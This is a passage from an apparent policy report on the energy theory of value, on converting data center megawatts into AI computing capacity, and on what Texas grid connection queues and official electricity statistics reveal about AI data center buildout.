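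Hayek also argued that engineers tend to treat saving energy as a goal in itself. Suppose one boiler costs $10,000 and burns $2,000 of coal a year, while another costs $50,000 and burns $1,000 of coal. The second boiler saves energy, but the extra $40,000 earns a return of only 2.5% a year. If another use of the money would earn 6%, buying the efficient boiler is a mistake. An energy account would not reveal this mistake, because it would not show that capital is scarce.

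Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge that no central office could collect, such as who has a spare machine this week or who could manage without a shipment of copper. Technocracy's daily records would have supplied some of this information. They would have shown that people bought every available violin, but not how much anyone would have given up to get one.

Hayek's argument works well against energy certificates but less well against Soddy, who had already conceded that energy could not establish relative values. It doesn't rule out a limit on total energy use. A government that limits the total doesn't need to know what each user wants, as long as users can decide how to use their shares and can trade them. Technocracy banned such trading, which would have answered much of Hayek's criticism.

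The economist David Huettner made a related objection to net energy analysis in the journal *Science* in 1976. Net energy analysis would rank two power plants equally if they needed the same energy to build and run, even if one needed ten times as many skilled workers. In general, a ranking by energy will match a ranking by cost only if energy is the only scarce input or the other inputs vary in proportion to it.

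Different forms of energy are not fully interchangeable. *Energy and Economic Theory* observes that when conversion losses are large, industry converts energy in only one direction. A power plant may burn three units of coal to make one unit of electricity, but nobody uses electricity to make coal, so their prices can differ widely. Odum's conversion factors allow for the losses, but they are based on how nature and industry made the energy, while buyers care about what they can do with it.

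Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen is a more surprising critic, because he was one of the economists who took thermodynamics most seriously. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he rejected what he called the "energetic" dogma, the belief that only energy matters, and argued that "matter matters, too". For example, an economy with unlimited energy could still run short of copper.

For example, the 73-day AI training run described earlier uses about 54 gigawatt-hours. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $4.3 million, while renting the chips at $2.50 per chip per hour costs $88 million. Electricity therefore accounts for about 5% of the rent. Most of the rest pays for chips, buildings and other things that are scarce for reasons other than energy.

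### The energy analysts' replies

An energy analyst would also count the energy used to make the chips and buildings, and to feed, house and educate the people who made them. With all of this included, energy might track economic value. Costanza and Herendeen made this idea testable in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984) by saying that an economy operates on an energy theory of value if economic value is proportional to a suitable measure of energy.

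Robert Costanza had reported such a relationship in American data, and Robert Herendeen had challenged it. They wrote the 1984 paper together to settle part of their disagreement. It uses data for 1963, 1967 and 1972 and addresses Herendeen's main remaining technical criticism, that the method itself had produced the relationship. They considered Huettner's charge of double counting already answered.

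Analysts often trace energy through an economy by following the money that industries pay one another. If steelmakers sell a tenth of their output, by value, to carmakers, the analyst assigns a tenth of the steel industry's energy to cars. Prices therefore affect the energy figures before anyone compares the two, which worried Herendeen. Costanza and Herendeen maintained that this effect did not explain their result.

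Even if the result were correct, a strong correlation between energy and value across whole industries wouldn't show that energy determines value. Large industries use more energy than small ones, but they also use more workers, floor space and paper. The correlation also gives little help in pricing a chair or a violin.

The relationship can also break down quickly in a changing industry. In the IEA figures given earlier, AI providers' revenue grew far faster than the electricity use of AI-focused data centers. Adding the energy used to make new chips might narrow this gap but is unlikely to close it.

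Some supporters of net energy analysis told the auditors that it should supplement economic analysis rather than replace it, and that its most useful results would be warnings, such as a yield that kept falling or came close to 1. They also said it would mislead if used alone. Importing oil, for example, looked extremely attractive in net energy terms because the importing country spent so little energy to get it, but the embargo had just shown the political drawbacks. Most of the economists' objections don't apply to this more modest use of the method, although the disagreement over which inputs to count remains.

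### A unit of value or a bound on activity

These schemes combined the idea that energy measures what things are worth with the idea that the energy available limits how much people can do. The two ideas are easier to judge separately.

Go back to the chairs and violins, and let *a* be the energy needed to make one chair and *b* the energy needed to make one violin. If the economy has a total of *E* to spend on them, the numbers it can make must satisfy:

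(*a* × chairs) + (*b* × violins) ≤ *E*

This limit on production holds however much people value chairs or violins. An energy theory of value adds the much stronger claim that their prices must be in the ratio *a* to *b*, which fails whenever skill, capital or materials are scarce in different proportions. The objections of Hayek, Huettner and Georgescu-Roegen apply mainly to this claim about prices and do not refute the limit on production.

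Technocracy's ceiling of 4 billion tons of coal was a limit on quantity, whereas its price of 5,000 calories for a violin would have expressed the violin's value in energy. Governments have set similar limits on warship tonnage, uranium enrichment and fishing without claiming that each unit has a fixed value.

A limit also makes it easier to decide what to count. In net energy analysis, counting the energy used for workers' housing can change which technology looks best. A regulator who limits a data center's electricity can measure it at the meter and leave out the housing. What the regulator counts still matters, because companies will try to move their energy use to wherever it isn't counted. But the regulator only needs a rule that inspectors can apply consistently, and doesn't have to trace everything that contributed to the final product.

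A megawatt-hour is enough for about 1.7 million chatbot messages at 0.6 watt-hours each, or about 3,300 AI-generated videos at an illustrative 300 watt-hours each. A company's energy supply limits how many of either it can produce, but the energy used doesn't measure their value. At these rates a video uses as much energy as 500 messages, but it may not be worth as much as 500 messages, and either may be worthless.

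The number of messages an energy limit allows also depends on efficiency. If engineers cut the energy per message to a tenth, the same megawatt-hour would allow 17 million messages. The Technocrats would have welcomed this, since they wanted people to have as many goods as possible. Someone using an energy limit to restrain AI has the opposite aim and would have to lower the limit as efficiency improved.

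### Energy as a future currency

The idea of energy as money has returned with the AI boom. Elon Musk told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that "Energy is the true currency" and "You can't legislate energy", according to a transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*. He was describing a distant future, like that of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people have no money and can have almost anything they want. Royle (2025) reported in *Bad luck, six-figure earners* that Musk predicted money will "disappear" as AI makes work irrelevant. The Technocrats also expected machines to make wages obsolete, but they had a far more detailed plan for what would follow.

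Musk's remark about legislation is correct about the limits on production, since a parliament can authorise more money overnight but can't create a power plant by passing a law. This doesn't mean energy would make a good currency, because a currency would have to determine who gets the last violin as well as how many violins an economy can make.

Musk also mentioned Bitcoin as a currency based on energy. Bitcoin miners use electricity to compete for new coins, but the network adjusts the difficulty of the competition to keep the supply on a fixed schedule. If all the miners doubled their electricity use, they would soon be sharing the same number of new coins as before.

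## Converting megawatts into computing capacity

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and the speed of those chips limits how many operations they can perform. To get from power to operations, start with the power the whole site draws. Dividing by the facility overhead removes cooling and leaves the power of the computing equipment. Dividing again by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the server around it, gives the number of chips. Multiplying by the rated speed gives their combined speed on paper, multiplying by utilisation gives the speed a real job reaches, and multiplying by the duration gives the total number of operations:

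*C* = *P* ÷ (*k* × *w*) × *s* × *u* × *t*

The table defines each symbol and gives its value for a site that draws 1 GW and contains only Nvidia H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Power drawn by the whole site | 1 billion watts |
| *k* | Facility overhead | 1.3 |
| *w* | Server power per chip | 1,000 watts |
| *s* | Rated speed of one chip | 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
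| *u* | Utilisation | 0.4 |
| *t* | Duration | 1.64 million seconds |
| *C* | Total operations | 10^27 FLOP |

At a 1 GW site, an overhead factor of 1.3 leaves 769 MW for the computing equipment, enough for about 770,000 chips at 1 kW each. Their combined rated speed is 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, or 6.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the site takes about 19 days to perform 10^27 operations, which is ten times the training threshold in the California and New York laws.

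The energy use shown on an electricity bill can replace *P* and *t*. Under the same assumptions, each kilowatt-hour the site buys powers about 2.2 × 10^18 operations, and 10^27 operations take 456 gigawatt-hours.

The formula can also convert computation into megawatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a developer would need roughly 20,000 H100s running constantly to perform 10^27 operations secretly within two years. At 1 kW per chip, plus 60% for cooling, they would draw 32 MW.

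### What a server really draws

The 10.2 kW given earlier for a server with eight H100s is Nvidia's rating, or 1.275 kW per chip. The figure of 1 kW per chip comes from measurements of the power such servers draw under heavy load.

For *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of one of these servers at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It drew 1.86 kW when idle. During eight hours of training a language model with 13 billion parameters, it drew a median of 7.92 kW and never more than 8.42 kW. In a test designed to push every component to its limit, it reached 8.48 kW, 17% below its rating.

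One server may not be typical of a large cluster, where chips spend time exchanging data. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, therefore combined the Brookhaven data with readings from a cloud company's training runs on up to 64 servers. The highest average for any job was 7.79 kW per server, which is 76% of the rating and just under 1 kW per chip. The largest language model in the data, trained on 64 servers, averaged 7.67 kW per server. Researchers often estimate training energy by multiplying rated power by running time, a method that Newkirk and colleagues found was off by 27–37%.

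Power was also a poor guide to how much work a server was doing. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, once with batches of 512 images and once with batches of 4,096. With small batches, the server drew a median of 4.68 kW and took almost 27 hours. With large batches, it drew 6.26 kW but finished in about five hours, using a quarter of the energy. Someone who measured only energy use would have thought the first run involved four times as much training.

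### Capacity and consumption need different figures

The choice between the rated and the measured figure for *w* depends on where *P* comes from. If *P* is a meter reading, the measured average is right, because both numbers describe actual use. If *P* is the site's capacity, dividing it by average use overestimates the number of chips, because the owner has to leave room for peaks.

For capacity, Epoch AI starts from the server's rated power and adds 14% for equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches, which comes to 1,453 watts per H100. A site with a capacity of 1 GW and an overhead of 1.3 would then hold about 530,000 H100s rather than 770,000, and would need 28 days rather than 19 to perform 10^27 operations.

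The two figures are reasonably consistent. If those 530,000 chips each drew 1 kW while training, with the same 14% for other equipment and the same overhead, the site would use about 780 MW. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI gives for AI data centers, which use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

Meta has published a rare account of how an operator makes this calculation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center with 150 MW for its computing equipment. Meta's planners calculated that it could hold 108,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kW each, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. They instead installed about 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

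At Epoch AI's allowance of 2,090 watts per GB200, the building would hold only 72,000 chips. Meta's number is higher mostly because it planned to run each chip at 960 watts, below the maximum of 1,200. At 1,200 watts, its planners expected to fit 74,000. Lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its power by 17% but its speed by only 5%, so the operator can fit in more chips and get more computing from the building.

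So *w* is partly the operator's choice, and nobody can be sure of it from a data sheet alone. Some capacity also goes unused. Meta's racks draw different amounts of power, and some of its switchboards reached their limits before others, which stranded 5–10% of the power.

Even a meter inside the building can be wrong. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently gave readings higher than the power the racks drew, and had to correct them using sensors upstream of the racks.

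### The same gigawatt with newer chips

The GB200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100's. Each one uses more power than an H100 but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so it needs much less power for the same rated speed. The sources give similar figures for the saving:

| Source | Power per H100 | Power per H100-equivalent, GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parshall, server rating | 1.28 kW | 0.66 kW | 0.52 |
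| Epoch AI, all computing equipment | 1.45 kW | 0.83 kW | 0.57 |
| Meta's plan, all computing equipment | 1.39 kW | 0.73 kW | 0.52 |

Meta's row uses the performance Meta projected for training large models rather than rated speed. Its planners expected each GB200 to do the work of 2.4 H100s at the lower power limit, close to the official ratio of 2.53.

If Blackwell servers, like H100 servers, draw about 80% of their rated power, Parshall's 0.66 kW becomes 0.53 kW, and a site drawing 1 GW supports 1.45 million H100-equivalents. The site would then perform 10^27 operations in about 10 days, instead of the 19 days in the earlier example. An observer could not detect this difference from the site's electricity supply.

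Computing capacity per megawatt can change substantially at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment, or 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 2,290 per megawatt.

These ratios hold better for large-scale language model training than for other work. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the later B300, and found the B300 slower on several tasks. It processed 24–27% less text with a 70-billion-parameter language model and was up to 5.6 times slower at one kind of image recognition. On the image tasks where it was slower, the B300 drew only 36–53% of its 1,100-watt limit, compared with at least 95% on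 an image model that suited it. A development version of the software that ran the model also caused a 2.1-fold difference in how long two B300 servers with identical chips took to begin an answer.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

Outsiders can apply the first half of the formula to OpenAI because it has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted the 2025 figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

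Epoch AI first had to decide whether the gigawatts included cooling, which Friar did not specify. It estimates a 90% chance that the figures cover only computing equipment. In the other 10% of cases, it divides them by an overhead factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's total.

OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips either. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing up to half a year for installation. The mix greatly affects the result. The 1.9 GW would amount to 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it all ran H100s, and 2.3 million if it all ran GB200s. The estimate of 1.74 million reflects a fleet with plenty of both.

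Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain input and got a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. It also made a separate estimate from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The close agreement is encouraging, but the same two methods differed more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25%.

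The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis. It starts from an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of that capacity probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less computing per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips. The result is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 but had spent only 42% as much on computing that year. Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or it may have paid less for its chips.

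### How wrong the answer can be

The table below lists the main sources of error and how much each could change the result. The last column shows the highest plausible value divided by the lowest. The range for utilisation is illustrative.

| Source of error | Range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or operating power | OpenAI: over 10 GW secured, 1.9 GW operating | More than 5 |
| Capacity or actual consumption | Sites use 50–80% of capacity | 1.6 |
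| Chip mix | All H100s or all GB200s | 1.8 |
| Number precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 1.7 |
| Share used to train one model | Less than 1% to 100% | More than 100 |

The share of computing used to train one model is by far the largest source of error, but it matters only when estimating how much computing went into a particular model. When estimating computing capacity, the largest source of error is the difference between planned and operating power.

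OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Four months earlier, it had been operating only 1.9 GW. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will cancel or scale back 51% of the giant data centers they proposed between 2021 and 2024. An analyst can avoid most of the error that comes from counting secured or proposed capacity by including only buildings that are already running.

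Uptime Institute also says giant data centers use 50–80% of their capacity. The share depends partly on the type of work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the servers all worked in step, while inference left about 21%.

For a site that is already running, the choice of number precision can double or halve the estimated computing capacity. At the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed, the gigawatt site would need 38 days rather than 19 to perform 10^27 operations. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets can also cause confusion because they usually list a speed that is twice as high and applies only when the chip can skip many of the calculations.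 Analysts can remove both problems by agreeing on one definition of chip speed. The choice of precision also has little effect on a count of H100-equivalents, because newer chips slow down by about the same proportion when they switch to 16-bit numbers.

The chip mix is a more serious problem for anyone who knows only a site's power, because no convention can settle it, but a purchase record or an inspection can. Utilisation is harder to check from outside. In the Brookhaven tests, the server drew almost the same power while training a language model (7.92 kW) as in a stress test of the AI chips alone (7.97 kW), although the useful work was completely different. Predicting the best utilisation a given job could reach and the power it would draw is an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

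Operators can also use electricity without getting useful work from it. Large training jobs pause repeatedly while chips exchange data, and if tens of thousands of chips pause together, the swings in power can endanger the grid. To prevent this, Meta runs a program that fills the pauses with pointless arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. This steadies the site's load, but it means some of the metered energy isn't used for training.

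Independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose an estimate of a running site's power could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the chip mix by 1.35 and utilisation by 1.3. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of about 2.5, but that is unlikely. The usual way to combine independent factors is to add the squares of their logarithms, take the square root and convert back from logarithms, which gives an error factor of about 1.7. The 1.4 for power is realistic, since Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power to be at least that close.

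Uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 is tolerable for many purposes, such as telling a 50 MW site from a 500 MW site or ranking OpenAI well above a small start-up. But it is too large to settle whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million that contains OpenAI's entire range.

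These methods are of little use for estimating the share of computing that goes to a single model. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents would need 20 hours to perform 10^26 operations, about the amount used to train a recent frontier model, and could perform 4.3 × 10^28 in a year. Someone who assumed that the whole fleet had spent the year training one such model would overestimate the model's training by a factor of more than 400. Inference and experiments took up most of the capacity, as described earlier.

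A single building's power supply sets a maximum size for any run there, but a lower estimate requires evidence of what the chips were doing.

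## Reading grid connection requests and official electricity data

A data center developer has to tell a utility how much power it wants, where and by when, often years before the site opens, and the utility meters the site once it is running. Government agencies collect some of these numbers. Outsiders see only a fraction of them, and the most widely quoted number, the total power developers have requested, is the worst guide to what they will build.

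### How a large customer gets connected

Texas is the easiest place to follow the process. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes regular totals for "large loads" (customers that want 75 MW or more). Other grid operators and utilities use similar steps, though not always in the same order.

The developer sends the local utility a connection request giving the site's location, peak demand and schedule. Engineers then study whether the new load would overload any lines and how the site would react to a fault on the grid. For this, the developer must supply a dynamic model, which is a computer simulation of the site's electrical behaviour. The developer also posts a deposit or other financial security, pays towards new lines and substations, and signs an interconnection agreement. After a final stability study, ERCOT approves energization,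 and the site can start to draw power.

| Stage | What the file contains | Who holds it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Location, peak demand, schedule | Utility and ERCOT | Totals by region, year and type of project |
| Study | Dynamic model, upgrades the grid needs | Utility and ERCOT | Total megawatts under review and approved |
| Deposit and agreement | Security, proof of land, contracts | Utility, and ERCOT when it asks | Some utilities' contracted totals |
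| Energization | Approval, then metered demand | Utility and ERCOT | Total approved and highest demand observed |

Outsiders can't look up individual projects in these reports. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) even merges some categories with fewer than five customers to protect those customers' data.

### Why the queue is not a forecast

Requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026, the total was about 474 GW, around 90% of it for data centers, ERCOT's chief executive told state senators (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The highest demand the Texas grid has ever served is 85.5 GW.

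Taking grid connection requests at face value, ERCOT forecast peak demand of 367.8 GW in 2032. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reported that ERCOT itself considered the forecast wrong.

A global comparison supports ERCOT's doubts. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 11, 2026) forecasts that the world's data centers will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, an average of 269 GW. If they run at 60–80% of capacity on average, they would need 336–448 GW of capacity worldwide. Developers have already requested about 427 GW for data centers in Texas alone.

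Most of these requests are at an early stage. ERCOT (2026) gave this breakdown in its monthly report for April:

| Status | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study and agreement requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Most of the projects outside the 1.3% were not scheduled to be running by April 2026, and some have start dates as late as 2033, so the 1.3% is not a fair success rate. A fair rate would be the share of projects scheduled to be running by a given date that were running by then. ERCOT considered using a "realization rate" of this kind to correct its forecast.

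The amount operating also depends on the definition. The 5.9 GW figure is the sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached, even if in different years. The March status update also gave monthly figures for the 9,042 MW of sites approved to energize. In one month, these sites' separate peaks added up to 3,883 MW, and the most they drew together at any one moment was 3,801 MW. Someone estimating how much computing is happening should start from the last figure. All of these totals include cryptocurrency miners and factories as well as data centers.

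The queue is so much larger than the grid partly because developers submit duplicate requests. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and doesn't know which utility can connect it first. It applies in four places, which adds 2,000 MW to the queues. If a landowner near one of the sites also applies, hoping to sell the connection to such a company, the total increase is 2,500 MW. Only one of the five requests leads to a data center, but each looks like a separate project to the utility that receives it.

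Withdrawals eventually remove some phantom requests, but new requests can arrive much faster. In February and early March 2026, cancellations slightly reduced the Texas total. Over the same period, ERCOT received 137 new submissions for about 140 GW, which it had not yet processed when it reported the decrease.

Real projects also take years to reach their requested size. A developer who asks for 1,000 MW may open one 100 MW building and add the others over five years. To estimate demand at a given date, an analyst can multiply the request by the chance that the project goes ahead, the share of its capacity that will be finished by then, and the share of finished capacity that the site will use on average. With illustrative values of 30%, 40% and 70%, a request for 1,000 MW becomes 84 MW. The chance of going ahead is the hardest of these to estimate, and it is much lower for a project with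 no studies than for one with its substation already built.

The late stages of the connection process are more useful. A large load in Texas must pass a quarterly stability study before it can energize, so the list for each study gives about half a year's warning. ERCOT (2026) expected six projects, totaling 1,959 MW, in the study for sites that plan to energize in the first quarter of 2027. If all six were AI data centers drawing that much power, they could run about 1.5 million H100-equivalents with H100 chips or 2.8 million with Blackwell chips, but the connection files don't show which chips a site will use.

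### Deposits, tariffs and sworn statements

Utilities and regulators can discourage phantom requests by making them expensive. Many utilities now have a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. It may include an application fee, a deposit and a minimum bill that the customer must pay even if it never uses the power.

The clearest result so far comes from Ohio Power, a utility on the PJM grid. Its tariff requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, so a company that signed four contracts for the same 500 MW data center would have to pay for 1,700 MW. According to BloombergNEF, the tariff cut the utility's pipeline from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States and covers all or part of 13 states. In January 2025, it forecast that data centers would add about 30 GW to peak demand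 across its whole territory by 2030, about as much as Ohio Power's pipeline alone had contained before the tariff.

PJM's figures are harder to compare with ERCOT's because large customers in PJM's territory have traditionally applied to local utilities, which then tell PJM how much growth to expect. This may change, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM and five other grid operators on June 18, 2026 to justify or reform their rules for large loads, according to Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas.

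Texas's security requirement deters poor speculators much more effectively than rich companies with duplicate requests. A developer has to post $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site, which is a lot for a speculator who holds only an option on some land. But at Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, a data center of that size would cost $15 billion, so a rich company could post security for four such requests for less than 1% of the cost of building one site.

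ERCOT can compare connection requests within its own territory, but it has no records of applications in other states, such as Ohio, so it depends on developers to disclose them. Under a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, and the rules that implement it, developers in Texas must disclose substantially similar connection requests. They must also describe their backup generators, their permits and how they plan to buy power. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the utility AEP Texas also asks about overlapping requests and planned generation.

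Texas added a further filter in June 2026 with Batch Zero, a one-time study that considers all qualifying projects together. To enter, a project needed a qualifying earlier study and a dynamic model by July 10. Vegas's preliminary count found about 205 GW eligible. Another 315 projects, with 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and 47 more, with 20 GW, had sent no model. These requirements excluded roughly 60% of the capacity counted. ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 models acceptable on first review.

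On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of data centers seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency sites approval to start drawing power, which held up 17 projects that had completed every other step. Their combined peak demand is expected to reach 6,608 MW over five years.

For the audit, ERCOT checks the statements developers made to qualify for Batch Zero. Depending on how a project qualified, its developer may have to swear that it has ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired a general contractor and confirmed who will use the power. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders, leases and the contract with the end customer, and it can inspect sites that want to energize before April 2027. It will disqualify large loads that fail the audit or don't respond. Its report is due on December 10, 2026,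 and state regulators are scheduled to meet a week later.

So the Texas data have improved, at least for the officials who hold them. In early 2025, a megawatt in the queue might have been backed by little more than a form, but one that passes the audit should have land, a deposit and a customer behind it. Regulators trusted the new filter enough that on June 18 they told ERCOT to base its adjusted forecast on Batch Zero's "base load", the projects that are furthest along, instead of on the historical realization rate (ERCOT 2026).

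This improves on raw requests, but the forecast could still be too high. In July, 65 GW qualified as base load, and another 25 GW might qualify. The 65 GW alone is three-quarters of the record peak. Late turbines or chips can still delay a project with real contracts by years, and a historical rate would at least have reflected such delays.

BloombergNEF is cautious about the filters. It finds stronger evidence for financial commitments than for rules about a project's maturity, and no evidence yet that Batch Zero has had a positive effect. Most of the policies are too new to judge. A shorter queue may also leave out real projects, because a developer who gives up on the grid may build a private power plant instead.

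### What official statistics cover

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects data on electricity sales from utilities and reports it in broad categories such as residential, commercial and industrial. Most data centers are counted as commercial, along with offices and shops, so their electricity use is not shown separately.

The EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners shows how hard it can be to collect better data. In January 2024, it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of the miners' electricity use, which let it skip the usual period for public comment. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey would take up their time and expose confidential information. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and in March the EIA agreed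 to destroy the answers it had received and start again with a public comment period. The dispute ended the survey before anyone could use the results, but it was mainly about procedure, so it did not establish that the government can't require such data.

The EIA began pilot surveys of data centers in 2026, but they cover only a few regions, so they can't give a national total. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in June, found that data center operators still had no standard duty to report their electricity use. Most big technology companies publish one figure for the whole organisation, so Amazon's could combine data centers with warehouses and grocery stores. A 2024 study of 13 major operators, cited by Maksimov, found that only Google had revealed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and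 Apple regularly reported their data centers' use separately.

The EU's yearly reporting rule for sites of 500 kilowatts or more is broader in principle. Operators must report their energy use, water use and other figures to a European database, and the first deadline was in September 2024. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt, and many operators failed to report in the first round, so the early totals were too low. The Commission publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps each site's figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular large site is missing.

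On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centers and similar loads. The first action the alert called for was to collect detailed information about these loads and write it into connection requirements.

NERC is concerned that many data centers can switch to backup power at the same moment. In Virginia, a voltage disturbance once caused 60 of them to disconnect, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand and forced operators to cut back power plants quickly. Data Center Frontier reports that ERCOT has found four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3.2 GW. To predict such events, engineers need to know how a site's protective equipment behaves second by second, but not what its computers are calculating.

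None of these records lists the chips inside a building. The Texas files come closest to identifying users, since some developers must confirm an end customer, but that customer may be a cloud company that rents the machines to several AI companies. The records also don't separate training from inference. Training can make power use swing in less than a second, according to Maksimov, while inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits. A billing meter that records one total every 15 minutes doesn't show these swings. Faster meters would, and researchers who want to find hidden training sites are interested in their readings.

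Size thresholds also keep projects out of the large-load queue. ERCOT's April snapshot had 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects between 25 and 75 MW that don't appear in the queue. Together they total 8.8 GW, more than all the large loads then operating. The audit includes some questions about them, but only about those that have not yet started to draw power.

### Power plants behind the fence

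A data center with its own power plant, as Colossus 1 had, can use electricity that no utility sells. BloombergNEF reports that slow grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas plants, especially in the United States. Developers intend to use many of these plants only until they get a grid connection, but BloombergNEF warns that once a plant is built, it may be cheaper to keep running it.

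BloombergNEF estimates that the gas plants announced at US data centers would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built them all. At an assumed 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would generate about 770 TWh a year, or an average of 88 GW. BloombergNEF also puts the increase in emissions at 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions, which would be closer to 150 million tonnes. For the smaller figure, BloombergNEF may have subtracted emissions from the grid electricity that the plants would replace. As with connection requests, companies will probably cancel many of the announced plants.

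Grid records can miss data centers that get their power on site. The Texas process covers data centers that share a site with a power plant and also connect to the grid, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). A site that never connects has no reason to file a request, so it would not appear in the queue. The EIA's annual inventory of power plants has a similar gap, since it covers only plants of 1 MW or more that connect to the grid or serve a site that does.

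A developer building a gas plant usually needs an air permit, and the application lists the number and size of the turbines and the most they may emit. These figures indicate the plant's maximum output rather than its actual use, and they may include spare turbines. Permits can also lag behind construction. In spring 2025, environmental campaigners photographed 35 turbines at Colossus 1 from the air, while xAI's permit application covered 15.

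Fuel is a better guide to actual electricity use. A gas plant that turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 21 million cubic feet of gas a day to supply 100 MW continuously. Interstate pipelines in the United States post the volumes scheduled at their delivery points, so an analyst can sometimes estimate a plant's output from its gas supply. But the estimate depends on the plant's efficiency, since the same gas would supply 158 MW in a modern plant with 60% efficiency, and a local pipeline may serve several customers through one delivery point. Solar panels and batteries leave no fuel record, although BloombergNEF finds that renewables have so far provided an extremely small share of on-site supply.

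Texas is closing some of the gap. Abbott's order told regulators to look at on-site generation plans, and developers already have to disclose their backup generators. Neither measure helps with a site that never applies for a grid connection.

### The dispute over mandatory reporting

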